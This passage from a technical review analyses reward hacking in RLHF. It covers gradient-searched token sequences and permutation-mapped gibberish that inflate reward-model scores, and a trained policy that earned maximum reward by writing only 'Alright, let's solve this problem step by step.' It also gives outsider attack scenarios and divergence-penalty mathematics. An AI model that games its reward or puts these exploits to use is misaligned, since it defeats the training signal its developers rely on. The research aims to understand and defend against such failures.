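Tiwari and colleagues had to combine the step scores into one reward. For the Skywork models, they used the last step's score because these models estimate the chance of success at each step. For the Qwen model, they used the lowest step score because it identifies the first wrong step. They added the extra tokens after the solution for Skywork. For Qwen, they put them between the question and the solution because tokens after a wrong step can't affect its score.

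As a first test, they added a single vector to the input of the smaller Skywork model and let it take any value. This raised the average reward substantially. But no real token corresponds to such a vector, so it can't be entered as text.

To get real tokens, they described each extra position $i$ by a set of probabilities $p_{i,v}$ over the vocabulary, so that the model receives something like a blend of tokens. The search maximises

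$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in\mathcal{B}} R(q,\tau\oplus e) \;-\; \lambda\,\Omega(e), \qquad \Omega(e) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{v} p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v}.$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of flawed solutions, $q$ a question, $\tau$ its solution, $e$ the extra tokens and $R$ the combined reward. $\Omega$ is the entropy of the blends. An even blend of two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 99-to-1 blend has 0.06, and a single token has zero.

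Over 1,000 updates, λ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1. Early on, the entropy term barely penalises blending tokens, so the search can move smoothly. Later, the term pushes each position towards one token.

Tiwari and colleagues then tested the finished sequences on flawed solutions to eight AIME problems from 2025 that the search had not used. Skywork and Qwen rewards mean different things, so they can be compared only within each model.

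| Model | Extra tokens | Reward on 2024 problems | Reward on 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | none | 0.237 | 0.305 |
| | 1 | 0.289 | 0.335 |
| | 50 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| | 100 | 0.954 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | none | 0.287 | 0.320 |
| | 1 | 0.222 | 0.261 |
| | 50 | 0.352 | 0.389 |
| | 100 | 0.346 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | none | 0.658 | 0.287 |
| | 1 | 0.355 | 0.309 |
| | 50 | 0.354 | 0.282 |
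| | 100 | 0.437 | 0.245 |

The attack works on the smallest model, where 100 tokens quadrupled the reward on the 2024 problems and tripled it on the new ones. The sequences contained mostly formatting and mathematical connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus", in no sensible order. They were also fairly stable when Tiwari and colleagues perturbed them. For 100 tokens, the surrounding region where the reward stayed high was 2.2 times as large as the region around random tokens.

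The larger Skywork model gained at most 0.07 on the new problems, and 100 tokens did no better than 50. With eight problems in each set, a gain that small could easily be noise. Tiwari and colleagues say the larger model's size gives it some protection, but a single pair of models is weak evidence for that.

### Did the minimum resist the attack?

The search gave worse results on the Qwen model. Tiwari and colleagues think this comes from taking the lowest step score, since raising one step's score lowers another's.

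Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, and the reward is the minimum, 0.2. If the extra tokens raise the third step to 0.95, the reward rises only to 0.7, the next-lowest score. If the same tokens also lower the second step to 0.1, the reward falls to 0.1. The gradient of the minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring step, so each update is computed without regard to its effect on the other steps.

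This is a reasonable account of why the search struggled, but it doesn't show that the Qwen model is hard to exploit. With no tokens added, the reward on the 2024 problems is 0.658. A competent search ought to find some harmless filler that keeps the reward close to that, but the best result here was 0.437. Most likely, any text inserted between the question and the solution lowers the reward somewhat, and 1,000 updates weren't enough to reverse the drop.

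The comparison with Skywork also doesn't isolate the effect of taking the minimum step score, because the Qwen model differs in its training and in where the extra tokens go. Scoring the same Qwen outputs by their last step would have isolated it, but Tiwari and colleagues don't report that test.

### What happened when a policy trained on these rewards

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on the 2024 problems, using a process reward model as the only source of reward. The reward model was the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model in one run and the Qwen process reward model in the other. The policy wrote normal text, with no token mapping.

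With Skywork, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

An ordinary policy therefore fully exploited the model that had resisted the gradient search. The gradient search could only add tokens to the flawed solution, whereas the policy could omit the solution. A response with no mathematics has no wrong step, so its lowest step score is very high. Using the minimum step score as the reward does not prevent this and may encourage it, because each additional step could lower the score.

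The Skywork policy did write out solutions, and Tiwari and colleagues checked how much of its reward came from style. On the 2025 problems, the average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy and 0.641 for the trained one. When they reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, its average fell to 0.472. By this measure, 43% of the gain came from wording. The other 57% survived the rewording, but accuracy was too low for most of it to have come from correct reasoning.

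The 2024 AIME had 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem solved. A model this small can solve very few AIME problems, so it had little chance of earning reward by solving them. The experiment shows that these rewards can rise to near their maximum with no gain in accuracy, but it can't show how much they would harm a policy capable of solving the problems.

### How the methods compare

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, a study of language models used as judges, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) estimate that strings made using gradients have a perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) between one million and 100 million. They then searched only among continuations that the judge rated as likely, and found strings with perplexities between 1 and 100 that still changed its verdict on an answer from "No" to "Yes".

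Perplexity matters for RLHF because a policy can only be rewarded for strings it writes. None of the reward-model studies here reports the perplexity of the strings it found, so the likelihoods in the table are judgements based on how the strings look. The last column also doesn't show that Tiwari and colleagues tested one fixed sequence on new problems, while Zhang and colleagues tested one trained policy, which could write a different string each time.

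| Method | Access needed | Readability | Likelihood under an ordinary policy | Does one string work across prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring every token | Scores only | Mostly ordinary words, with some code | High for "love", very low for code | Nearly the same ranking for "best" and "greatest"; a few tokens also do well on "worst" |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | Gradients and scores | On topic but ungrammatical | Very low | Not tested on rewards; each prompt had its own search |
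| Vectors forced towards tokens | Gradients | Real words, no sentences | Low | Yes on Skywork 1.5B, barely on Skywork 7B, no on Qwen 7B |
| Reinforcement learning through a mapping (TOMPA) | Scores only | Gibberish | Extremely low | One policy worked on 100 new prompts; no test of a single fixed string |

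## Could this happen in real RLHF training?

Real RLHF training probably wouldn't produce the kind of gibberish that TOMPA does. Policies trained without a token mapping and allowed to over-optimise a score usually end up producing odd formatting, padding or empty answers, all of which are still readable. But gibberish can also do damage outside training, and the risk depends on who is searching for it.

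| Who is searching | What they control | What feedback they get | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: a policy in ordinary training | The policy produces only its own responses, starting from fluent text; the developer sets everything else | A score for each response | A worse chatbot or a wasted training run |
| An outsider who can query a scorer | Any text they submit | A score, or just a pass or fail | Bad text passes a filter, or a bad model ranks highly |
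| A researcher testing the reward model | Everything, including the mapping and the penalty | Scores, often a gold score, sometimes gradients | None directly, but wrong conclusions if the test is too unlike real training |

### When nobody is attacking

In ordinary training, the policy comes across an exploit by chance, without anyone designing it. Gibberish is one of the less dangerous results because anyone who reads a few responses will see that the run has failed, while flattery is much easier to miss.

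But somebody has to read the responses. verl, the training library that TOMPA used, logs no validation responses by default, according to its *Config Explanation*. A developer who kept that default might check only the reward curve, which would look excellent.

### When an outsider can query the scorer

An outsider might want an undeserved high score for a text from a leaderboard or a filter that selects training data. Gibberish has already worked against similar targets. Zhang and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who used structured gibberish to disrupt the templates of automatic benchmarks and got high scores for trivial models. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who showed that empty characters and malformed tokens can expose weaknesses in the models that check answers during reinforcement learning.

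The outsider's main problem is getting the hundreds of thousands of scores that a search like TOMPA needs. If the scorer is an open model, the outsider can download a copy, run the whole search privately and submit only the finished text. This scenario is plausible for the models TOMPA attacked, because verl's documentation uses an earlier Skywork model as its example reward model.

If the reward model is secret, searching for attacks on an open substitute looks unpromising, because the attacks in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* transferred weakly at best.

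Hiding the exact score would make the search harder, but perhaps not impossible. Suppose a service reveals only whether a response outscores GPT-5's. Before any training, 9 of the permutation attack's 800 responses (1.125%) already outscored GPT-5's on the Llama-based reward model. If those successes were spread evenly, about 9% of groups of eight would contain at least one, and GRPO could learn from those groups. But the successes may well be concentrated on a few prompts where GPT-5's own answer scored badly.

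### When a researcher runs the attack

Researchers look for exploits to learn how large a reward model's errors are. Tiwari and colleagues describe their gradient-based token search as a worst-case bound, and they use ordinary reinforcement learning to test separately what happens in training.

A gibberish string that scores +43 proves that the reward model can be at least that wrong, but failing to find one proves very little about the model's robustness. The process reward model that resisted the gradient search later gave the maximum score to a policy that wrote no mathematics.

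In their Rényi proposal, Zhang and colleagues already know that the reward model is exploitable, and instead use the attack to test how different penalties cope with a badly wrong reward. They also run a second set of experiments in which they make the rewards heavy-tailed themselves. For this purpose, it matters less whether an ordinary policy would ever find the gibberish than whether the penalty involves the same trade-off between reward and drift as it would in real training.

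### Text or token numbers?

In the April 2026 version of the TOMPA paper, the reward model receives raw token numbers. In the revision, it receives text that is formatted and tokenised in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues report the same mean scores for identity mapping in both versions: +33.64 against the Llama-based model and +16.86 against the Qwen-based one.

The procedure in the revision is the more realistic threat, because converting tokens to text and back removes unusual token splits. In an example from Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a guide to training models that use tools, a policy writes "hello" as "he" followed by "llo". An exploit that relied on such a split would work only for someone who could send token IDs directly, but anyone who can submit text can use an exploit that survives the conversion.

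Real training software mostly passes responses to the reward model as text, and verl's configuration guide says it decodes each response by default. Users can turn decoding off if the policy and the reward model have identical chat templates, which implies that the reward model then receives the policy's token numbers directly. This is mostly harmless when the two models share a tokenizer, because each number means the same thing to both. Unusual splits such as "he" and "llo" would still reach the reward model, but a random permutation would not arise on its own.

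A token mapping would most plausibly enter a real run through a configuration error. If someone mistakenly turned off decoding for a reward model from another family, the reward model would interpret the policy's token IDs using its own vocabulary, which is identity token mapping. With a Llama policy and a Qwen-based reward model, every ID would be valid in the reward model's vocabulary, so the software might not crash, though a developer would probably notice the very low initial rewards. Hugging Face describes a comparable silent bug, in which training software converts a conversation to text and back, then updates the policy on tokens the policy never generated.

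### Would a normal pipeline remove special tokens?

The identity attack on the Llama-based model fills its outputs with reserved placeholders, so removing special tokens might be enough to stop it. Software can leave special tokens out when it decodes token numbers into text. It can also treat a placeholder's written name as ordinary characters when it tokenises text, instead of turning the name back into a single special token.

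Developers choose whether to keep special tokens in text, and that choice can differ within one program. A copy of some verl code on Hugging Face leaves special tokens out when it prints sample responses. If a pipeline did this but kept special tokens in the text it scored, a developer could see a few harmless fragments while the reward model received a page of placeholders.

These placeholders aren't in an ordinary Qwen policy's vocabulary. The policy would have to spell out their names piece by piece, which it would almost never do by chance, but an outsider could paste the names in.

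Zhang and colleagues don't report how the identity attack's outputs score without the placeholders. The score might fall sharply, since the placeholders make up so much of the text.

Removing special tokens wouldn't fix the reward model. The permutation attack leaves these tokens unchanged, so a placeholder reaches the reward model only if the policy writes it, which an ordinary chat model hardly ever does. The permutation attack still scored higher than the identity attack on the Llama-based model, so the high scores don't seem to depend on placeholders.

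The identity attack on the Qwen-based model is even better evidence. Its policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has token numbers only up to 128,255. Qwen's control tokens have much higher numbers (the one that opens a turn is 151,644 in Hugging Face's examples), so this mapping can't produce them, and no number needs clamping. The attack still averaged +16.86, about twice GPT-5's +8.12, and 97.9% of its responses beat GPT-5's.

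The permutation attack on the same model did slightly worse, with a mean of +14.81 and a success rate of 92.9%. Its printed example contains the markers that open and close a model's private reasoning, probably because Qwen3-8B normally writes them and the permutation leaves them unchanged. A filter for these markers would remove them but leave the programming terms and mixed-language fragments around them.

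### What policies do without a mapping

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed with no attacker involved. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge its answers. They used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, with normalised rewards. On 5,000 other questions, the trained model wrote generic text with no content instead of answering.

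This resembles what happened when Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to generate a promise of a step-by-step solution and then stop. In both cases the policy produced text that sounds like the start of an answer, which is much simpler than gibberish.

Other runs produced odd formatting. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that policies trained well past their best point often still wrote good answers, with minor oddities such as too much formatting. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) saw a small policy fool its judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which is about as close to gibberish as any of these runs came.

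So policies seem to find readable or empty exploits first. The evidence is weaker on what they would find later, partly because several of these scorers have a maximum score. Once a policy gets 1.0 from a process reward model for a single sentence, it can't gain reward by switching to another exploit. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no maximum, so if a flattering answer scores +25 and a page of code fragments scores +43, a policy that has learned to flatter can still gain reward by switching to code fragments. Runs against scorers with a maximum can't show whether a policy would eventually make that switch.

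### Is the attack artificial?

The setup is artificial in that no developer would deliberately put a random permutation between a policy and its reward model. Without the permutation, the policy starts from fluent text, and its reward would probably have to fall a long way before gibberish began to raise it. The policy is also unlikely to jump straight to high-reward gibberish. In a run with 770,000 responses, it would probably never sample a string with a probability of one in a billion.

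TOMPA's other settings are less artificial than they look. Its learning rate matches the one in verl's example optimiser settings, and verl's KL penalties are off by default. Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. But it remains common in RLHF with a learned reward model, so a run without it is still a harsher test than most chatbots' training.

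Defenders of the attack can reply that the mapping helps find the reward model's errors but doesn't create them. The reward model gives a text the same score whether a permutation, a person or an ordinary policy produced it. The policy could also write essentially the same strings without the mapping, though at the start of training it almost never would. A longer run, more varied sampling or a better search method could partly make up for this.

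Some evidence supports this reply. The attack policy in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* used no mapping, yet it produced long responses with gibberish in the middle that a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored highly. The policy was trained to find such failures, since it was rewarded for responses that a second reward model scored low. But the result shows that a policy can get from fluent text to at least some nonsense.

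It also suggests how a policy could move from normal answers to gibberish without losing reward in between. If a reward model tolerates some gibberish inside a good answer, a policy could keep most of the answer and add the gibberish a little at a time. Zhang and colleagues found low scores when they truncated their gibberish, but those scores don't rule this out because the shortened responses contained no good answer.

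Researchers could test this directly with little compute by taking GPT-5's answers to the 100 test prompts, replacing more and more of each answer with the attack's output, and scoring every mixture. If the score dropped steeply before it rose, an ordinary policy would probably keep writing readable text. If the score hardly dropped, a policy could drift into gibberish without losing much reward, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy would have to prevent that.

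## When can a divergence penalty stop reward exploitation?

A divergence penalty stops an exploit when the penalty for drifting towards it exceeds the extra reward it earns. The size of the penalty depends on how unlikely the exploit is under the reference policy, how often the trained policy produces it, and which divergence is used. KL and Rényi divergence are equal for a policy that always produces the same very unlikely string, but they differ greatly if it produces that string only occasionally.

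### The cost of one string

Suppose the reference policy writes some high-scoring string with probability $q$. The trained policy writes it with probability $p$ and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The KL divergence is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\approx\; p\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

The second term is never lower than $-p$, so it hardly matters when $q$ is tiny.

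For an order α greater than 1, the Rényi divergence is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Rényi divergence of order α averages a power of the ratio before taking the logarithm, so a few huge ratios can dominate the average. It approaches KL as α approaches 1 and never falls as α rises. If one response's probability rises from 1% to 10% and all the others shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is 0.14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while the Rényi divergence is 0.60 at order 2 and 2.05 at order 10. As the order increases further, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, here log 10, or 2.30.

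For the single exploit, order 2 gives

$$D_2 \approx \log\left(1+\frac{p^2}{q}\right).$$

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues searched for a string that a reward model would overrate, and their result gives a real value for $q$. The best string they found had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama 2-chat, their reference policy. At 133 tokens, that is about 10 nats per token, roughly as unlikely as random picks from the model's 32,000-token vocabulary. The table shows how far a policy diverges from the reference when it writes this string more or less often.

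| How often the policy writes the string | KL (nats) | Order-2 Rényi (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.13 | 1,321 |
| 1% | 13.35 | 1,330 |
| 50% | 669 | 1,338 |
| 100% | 1,340 | 1,340 |

The KL penalty grows roughly in proportion to how often the policy generates the string. The Rényi penalty is close to its maximum even when the policy rarely generates the string, so generating it more often adds very little.

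Kwa and colleagues also get 13.35 nats for the 1% case, but their arithmetic has sign errors. Their printed formula, 0.01 × (log 0.01 − 1339.70), equals −13.44, and they need +1339.70 to get 13.35. They state the gain in average reward as 0.02571, but the printed expression, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190. Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives 0.02571, so the reference policy's average reward was probably −0.3329 and they dropped a minus sign.

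The errors don't affect their conclusion, since a gain of two or three hundredths of a point is tiny for a divergence of 13.35 nats. A policy that kept only the best one in 630,000 of its ordinary responses would have the same divergence, and Kwa and colleagues point out that this kind of selection would increase reward far more.

### Why heavy tails defeat KL

That string was a bad bargain because it was extremely unlikely and didn't score very highly. The bargain improves if very high scores are less rare. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$. The reward is heavy-tailed if

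$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad\text{for every } a>0,$$

which means that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution has a light tail by this definition.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a policy with an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below ε. Their proof constructs such a policy. It raises the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the mean. The KL cost is at most about

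$$\frac{c}{t}\,\big(-\log \bar F(t)\big),$$

and with a heavy tail, $-\log\bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$. The cost therefore shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, while the gain stays the same.

If a reward has the tail $\bar F(t)=e^{-\sqrt t}$ under the reference policy, its mean is 2 and the probability of a score above 10,000 is $e^{-100}$. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds about 10 points to the mean. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then 0.001 × (100 − 6.9), or about 0.09 nats, while the order-2 Rényi divergence is 100 − 13.8, or about 86 nats. The last column of the table below gives the KL divergence for a similar gain under the light tail $e^{-t}$.

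| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | Gain in mean | KL | Order-2 Rényi | KL with tail $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.67 | 5.4 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.09 | 86 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.01 | 977 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make its KL penalty arbitrarily small by shifting towards rarer and higher scores, but this makes the Rényi penalty much larger.

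A short argument shows that no cleverer construction gets around order 2. If the reward has standard deviation σ under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{e^{D_2}-1}.$$

In this example σ is about 4.5, so capping the order-2 divergence at 0.09 nats keeps the mean from rising by more than 1.4 points. Capping the KL divergence at the same value does not limit how far the mean can rise.

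The theorem about scores also applies to language models because a reward model scores only the finished response. The construction can multiply the probability of every response scoring above $t$ by the same factor. The resulting probabilities of whole responses determine the new policy's next-token probabilities.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but no more quality than it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

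The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, and quality might then grow too. They worry more about setups that cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold it near a target. Once proxy reward is large, a policy in such a setup can gain more by making its exploits more extreme than by writing better answers.

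### What light tails guarantee

If the reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence limits the average reward, and the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its reward. Since the reward is the sum of quality and error, the exponential splits into a separate factor for each. When quality and error are independent, the policy selects for quality as strongly as it would without the error.

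This result depends heavily on the error being independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues admit that real reward models seem to violate that assumption. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high proxy rewards (quality plus error) then come almost entirely from responses with quality between −1 and 1 and a large error. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0, but it should be 1, because responses with quality near 1 need slightly less error to reach a given proxy reward. With either limit, selecting harder for proxy reward stops improving quality.

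They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why true performance fell in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. If so, most reward hacking so far has had little to do with heavy tails, and a regulariser built for heavy tails may not fix it.

### Were reward models heavy-tailed in 2024?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had written after five random starting tokens.

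The small model's scores looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama responses. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret because they had a slight right skew and one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail, while another standard diagnostic was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama responses because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random token sampling.

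A sample of 16,000 responses contains few, if any, outcomes much rarer than one in 16,000, or 9.7 nats. To search for rarer high-reward responses, "Catastrophic Goodhart" ran Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster variant of GCG, against Starling for 1,000 iterations. The best string scored 2.24, and a policy that always produced it would have a divergence of 1,340 nats from the reference model. The paper concluded that open reward models appeared light-tailed, but warned that a stronger search might find something worse.

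These results are now mainly of historical interest because both models are old and the search was short. TOMPA later got scores above +40 from a much newer reward model, but this doesn't show whether that model's reward is heavy-tailed.

### Why one string doesn't make a heavy tail

A single high-scoring string does not show that a reward model's scores have a heavy tail, because a heavy tail depends on how probable high scores are. Suppose the scores for ordinary responses follow a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance of a score at least 62 points above average is then about $e^{-80}$. If an attack finds a string that scores that highly but has a probability of $e^{-500}$ under the reference policy, the string is rarer than the normal distribution would predict, so it is not evidence of a heavy tail. To argue for a heavy tail, a researcher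 would need to show that the total probability of all strings scoring above a given level falls slowly as that level rises.

"Heavy-tailed reward model" is shorthand for a property of the reward model and the reference policy together. The same reward model can look heavy-tailed for one policy and light-tailed for another that almost never writes the high-scoring strings.

Strictly speaking, no real reward model has a heavy-tailed reward distribution. Only finitely many token sequences exist up to a given length, so the reward is bounded and its distribution can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

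For any real model, then, the gain in reward approaches zero as the KL divergence does, but it can do so slowly. If scores span 60 points, Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL to differences in probability, still allows a gain of up to about 4 points at a divergence of 0.01 nats. The heavy-tail theorems are best read as describing the range between ordinary scores and the maximum, where a few rare strings may add a lot of reward for little divergence.

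### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a known reward, the best policy under a KL penalty has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

*GARDO* (2025), a paper about training diffusion models, shows that the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs is their ratio under the reference policy multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards.

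Suppose the exploit scores $A$ points more than everything else, and everything else scores the same. Its odds under the best policy are

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{q}{1-q}\;e^{A/\beta}.$$

When $q$ is tiny, the exploit makes up more than half of responses if $A/\beta$ exceeds $-\log q$. If the other responses vary in score, the higher-scoring ones also gain probability. The exploit's advantage over the reference policy's average score must then be at least this large, and usually larger, for it to make up more than half.

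For $A$, we use the rise of about 62 points that Zhang and colleagues saw in TOMPA's permutation attack, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Under a KL penalty, a single response with that advantage would dominate only if its tokens were likely enough under the reference policy. The last column gives the geometric mean probability per token that this requires.

| Penalty weight β | Largest affordable $-\log q$ | Nats per token | Average probability per token |
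|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 620 | 0.30 | 74% |
| 0.01 | 6,200 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 62,000 | 30 | far below a random pick |

With β at 1 on the reward model's own scale, the penalty would stop the gibberish unless the reference policy predicted each token with about 97% confidence, which is impossible for unrelated tokens. With β at 0.001, the penalty wouldn't stop even a string of random tokens, each of which adds about 12 nats to the divergence with a vocabulary of 128,000.

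The middle of the table is less reassuring because the attack's outputs are very repetitive, and language models predict repeated text easily. Suppose the first 48 tokens contribute 10 nats each to the divergence, and the reference policy then predicts each of the remaining 2,000 with 98% confidence. The total is about 520 nats, so the penalty is about 52 with β at 0.1 and 520 with β at 1. A 62-point reward advantage would outweigh the first penalty but not the second.

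The condition also applies to groups of strings. If a million variants score equally well and are equally likely, $q$ is their total probability, which reduces the divergence by 13.8 nats compared with a single variant.

The 62-point figure is too high for an ordinary policy, because a policy that already writes answers as good as GPT-5's would gain only about 26 points by switching to the gibberish. With β at 1, the required confidence rises to nearly 99%. The same β is even stricter under GRPO, because no standardised advantage in a group of eight can exceed about 2.6.

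### The best policy under a Rényi limit

The exponential formula does not give a valid policy when rewards are heavy-tailed. Its probabilities can sum to one only if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy is finite, and with a heavy tail that average is infinite, however large β is.

In the Rényi proposal, Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy when the Rényi divergence has to stay below a fixed budget ε:

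$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The policy never produces a response that scores below the threshold $t$, and it reweights the rest by a power of the amount by which their scores exceed $t$. The threshold is set so that the policy uses exactly the whole budget.

Suppose one response exceeds the threshold by 10 points and another by 20. At order 2, the second response gets twice the boost of the first. At order 3, it gets only 1.4 times the boost, because higher orders make the reweighting flatter. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would get about 22,000 times the boost. The Rényi formula also requires much weaker assumptions about the reward than the KL formula does. At order 2, finite variance is enough.

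An exception arises when the budget ε is large. If the top-scoring responses have total probability $m$ under the reference policy and ε is at least $-\log m$, the best policy puts all its probability on those responses. Zhang and colleagues call this case degenerate and say that it rarely occurs in continuous problems. But text is discrete, and a language model gives every token sequence some probability, so some finite budget always allows the policy to collapse onto the highest-scoring string. For long gibberish, that budget may be hundreds or thousands of nats, far more than anyone would choose.

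### A limit and a penalty behave differently

RLHF software usually subtracts a divergence penalty from the reward instead of enforcing a limit on the divergence. For KL this makes little practical difference, since the best policy has the same exponential form either way. For Rényi it makes a large difference, because a policy that always writes the same string receives a penalty of $-\log q$ at every order, as it does under KL, where $q$ is the reference model's probability of that string.

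If an exploit has a 62-point reward advantage and a 40-nat penalty, with β at 1, a policy that writes only the exploit comes out 22 points ahead under either KL or order-2 Rényi. Under KL, reward minus penalty rises steadily as the policy writes the exploit more often. Under order-2 Rényi, it first falls to about 31 points below its starting value, when the policy writes the exploit about 3% of the time, before rising to the same +22.

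So a Rényi penalty puts a barrier in front of the exploit without increasing the penalty for full collapse. Training that moves in small steps will probably not cross this barrier, but a sudden large change in the policy could. Neither calculation includes the difficulty of finding such an unlikely string.

### How far proxy reward can rise

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a policy can gain for a given Rényi divergence. They assume that the reward's tail is no heavier than a Weibull tail:

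$$\Pr(|r|\ge t)\;\le\;2\exp\!\big(-(t/K)^{\theta}\big).$$

The parameter θ is 2 for a normal distribution and 1 for an exponential one, and anything below 1 allows heavy tails. The tail $e^{-\sqrt t}$ has θ equal to one half. Their theorem states that for any policy and any order above 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\;\le\;C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+C_{\alpha,\theta}\big]^{1/\theta}+2\Big).$$

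Here $C$ measures the spread of the reward around its average under the reference policy, and $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ depends only on the order and the tail. Limiting a policy's Rényi divergence limits how much proxy reward it can gain, even when the tail is heavy, but limiting its KL divergence does not.

The right-hand side grows with the smallest possible power of the divergence. A policy that keeps only the best fraction $e^{-D}$ of its responses has a divergence of $D$ at every order. With a Weibull tail, those responses score roughly $D^{1/\theta}$, so no valid upper bound can grow more slowly than that.

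The new theorem's constants make its bound loose when the divergence is small. For the tail $e^{-\sqrt t}$ at order 2, $C$ is about 5 and $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ is about 9. The bound on the gain is then about 1,600 points even for a policy that hasn't moved, when the true gain is zero and the average reward is only 2. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is far tighter at small divergences because it goes to zero when the divergence does. At large divergences it grows exponentially, and the new theorem's bound is tighter.

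The theorem is also little help in choosing the order. Its constant grows without bound as α approaches 1, where Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence, and is the same for every order above 2. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer order 10 to order 2 at the same divergence. A higher order is stricter at the same β only because the same change in the policy produces a larger divergence.

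A second theorem covers best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the reference policy writes $n$ responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Under a technical assumption about how rewards relate to responses, Zhang and colleagues show that

$$D_\alpha(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}\;\le\;\log n.$$

By the previous theorem, the gain then grows at most like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. With 16 samples, the order-2 divergence is at most 2.1 nats.

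Best-of-$n$ can only choose among $n$ samples from the reference policy, so it can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it was under that policy. With the tail $e^{-\sqrt t}$, the best of a thousand responses scores about 58 on average and the best of a million about 209. Finding a score above 10,000 would take about $e^{100}$ samples. If one of the samples is an exploit, best-of-$n$ still picks it, so it doesn't protect against exploits that the reference policy produces fairly often.

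### Proxy reward isn't quality

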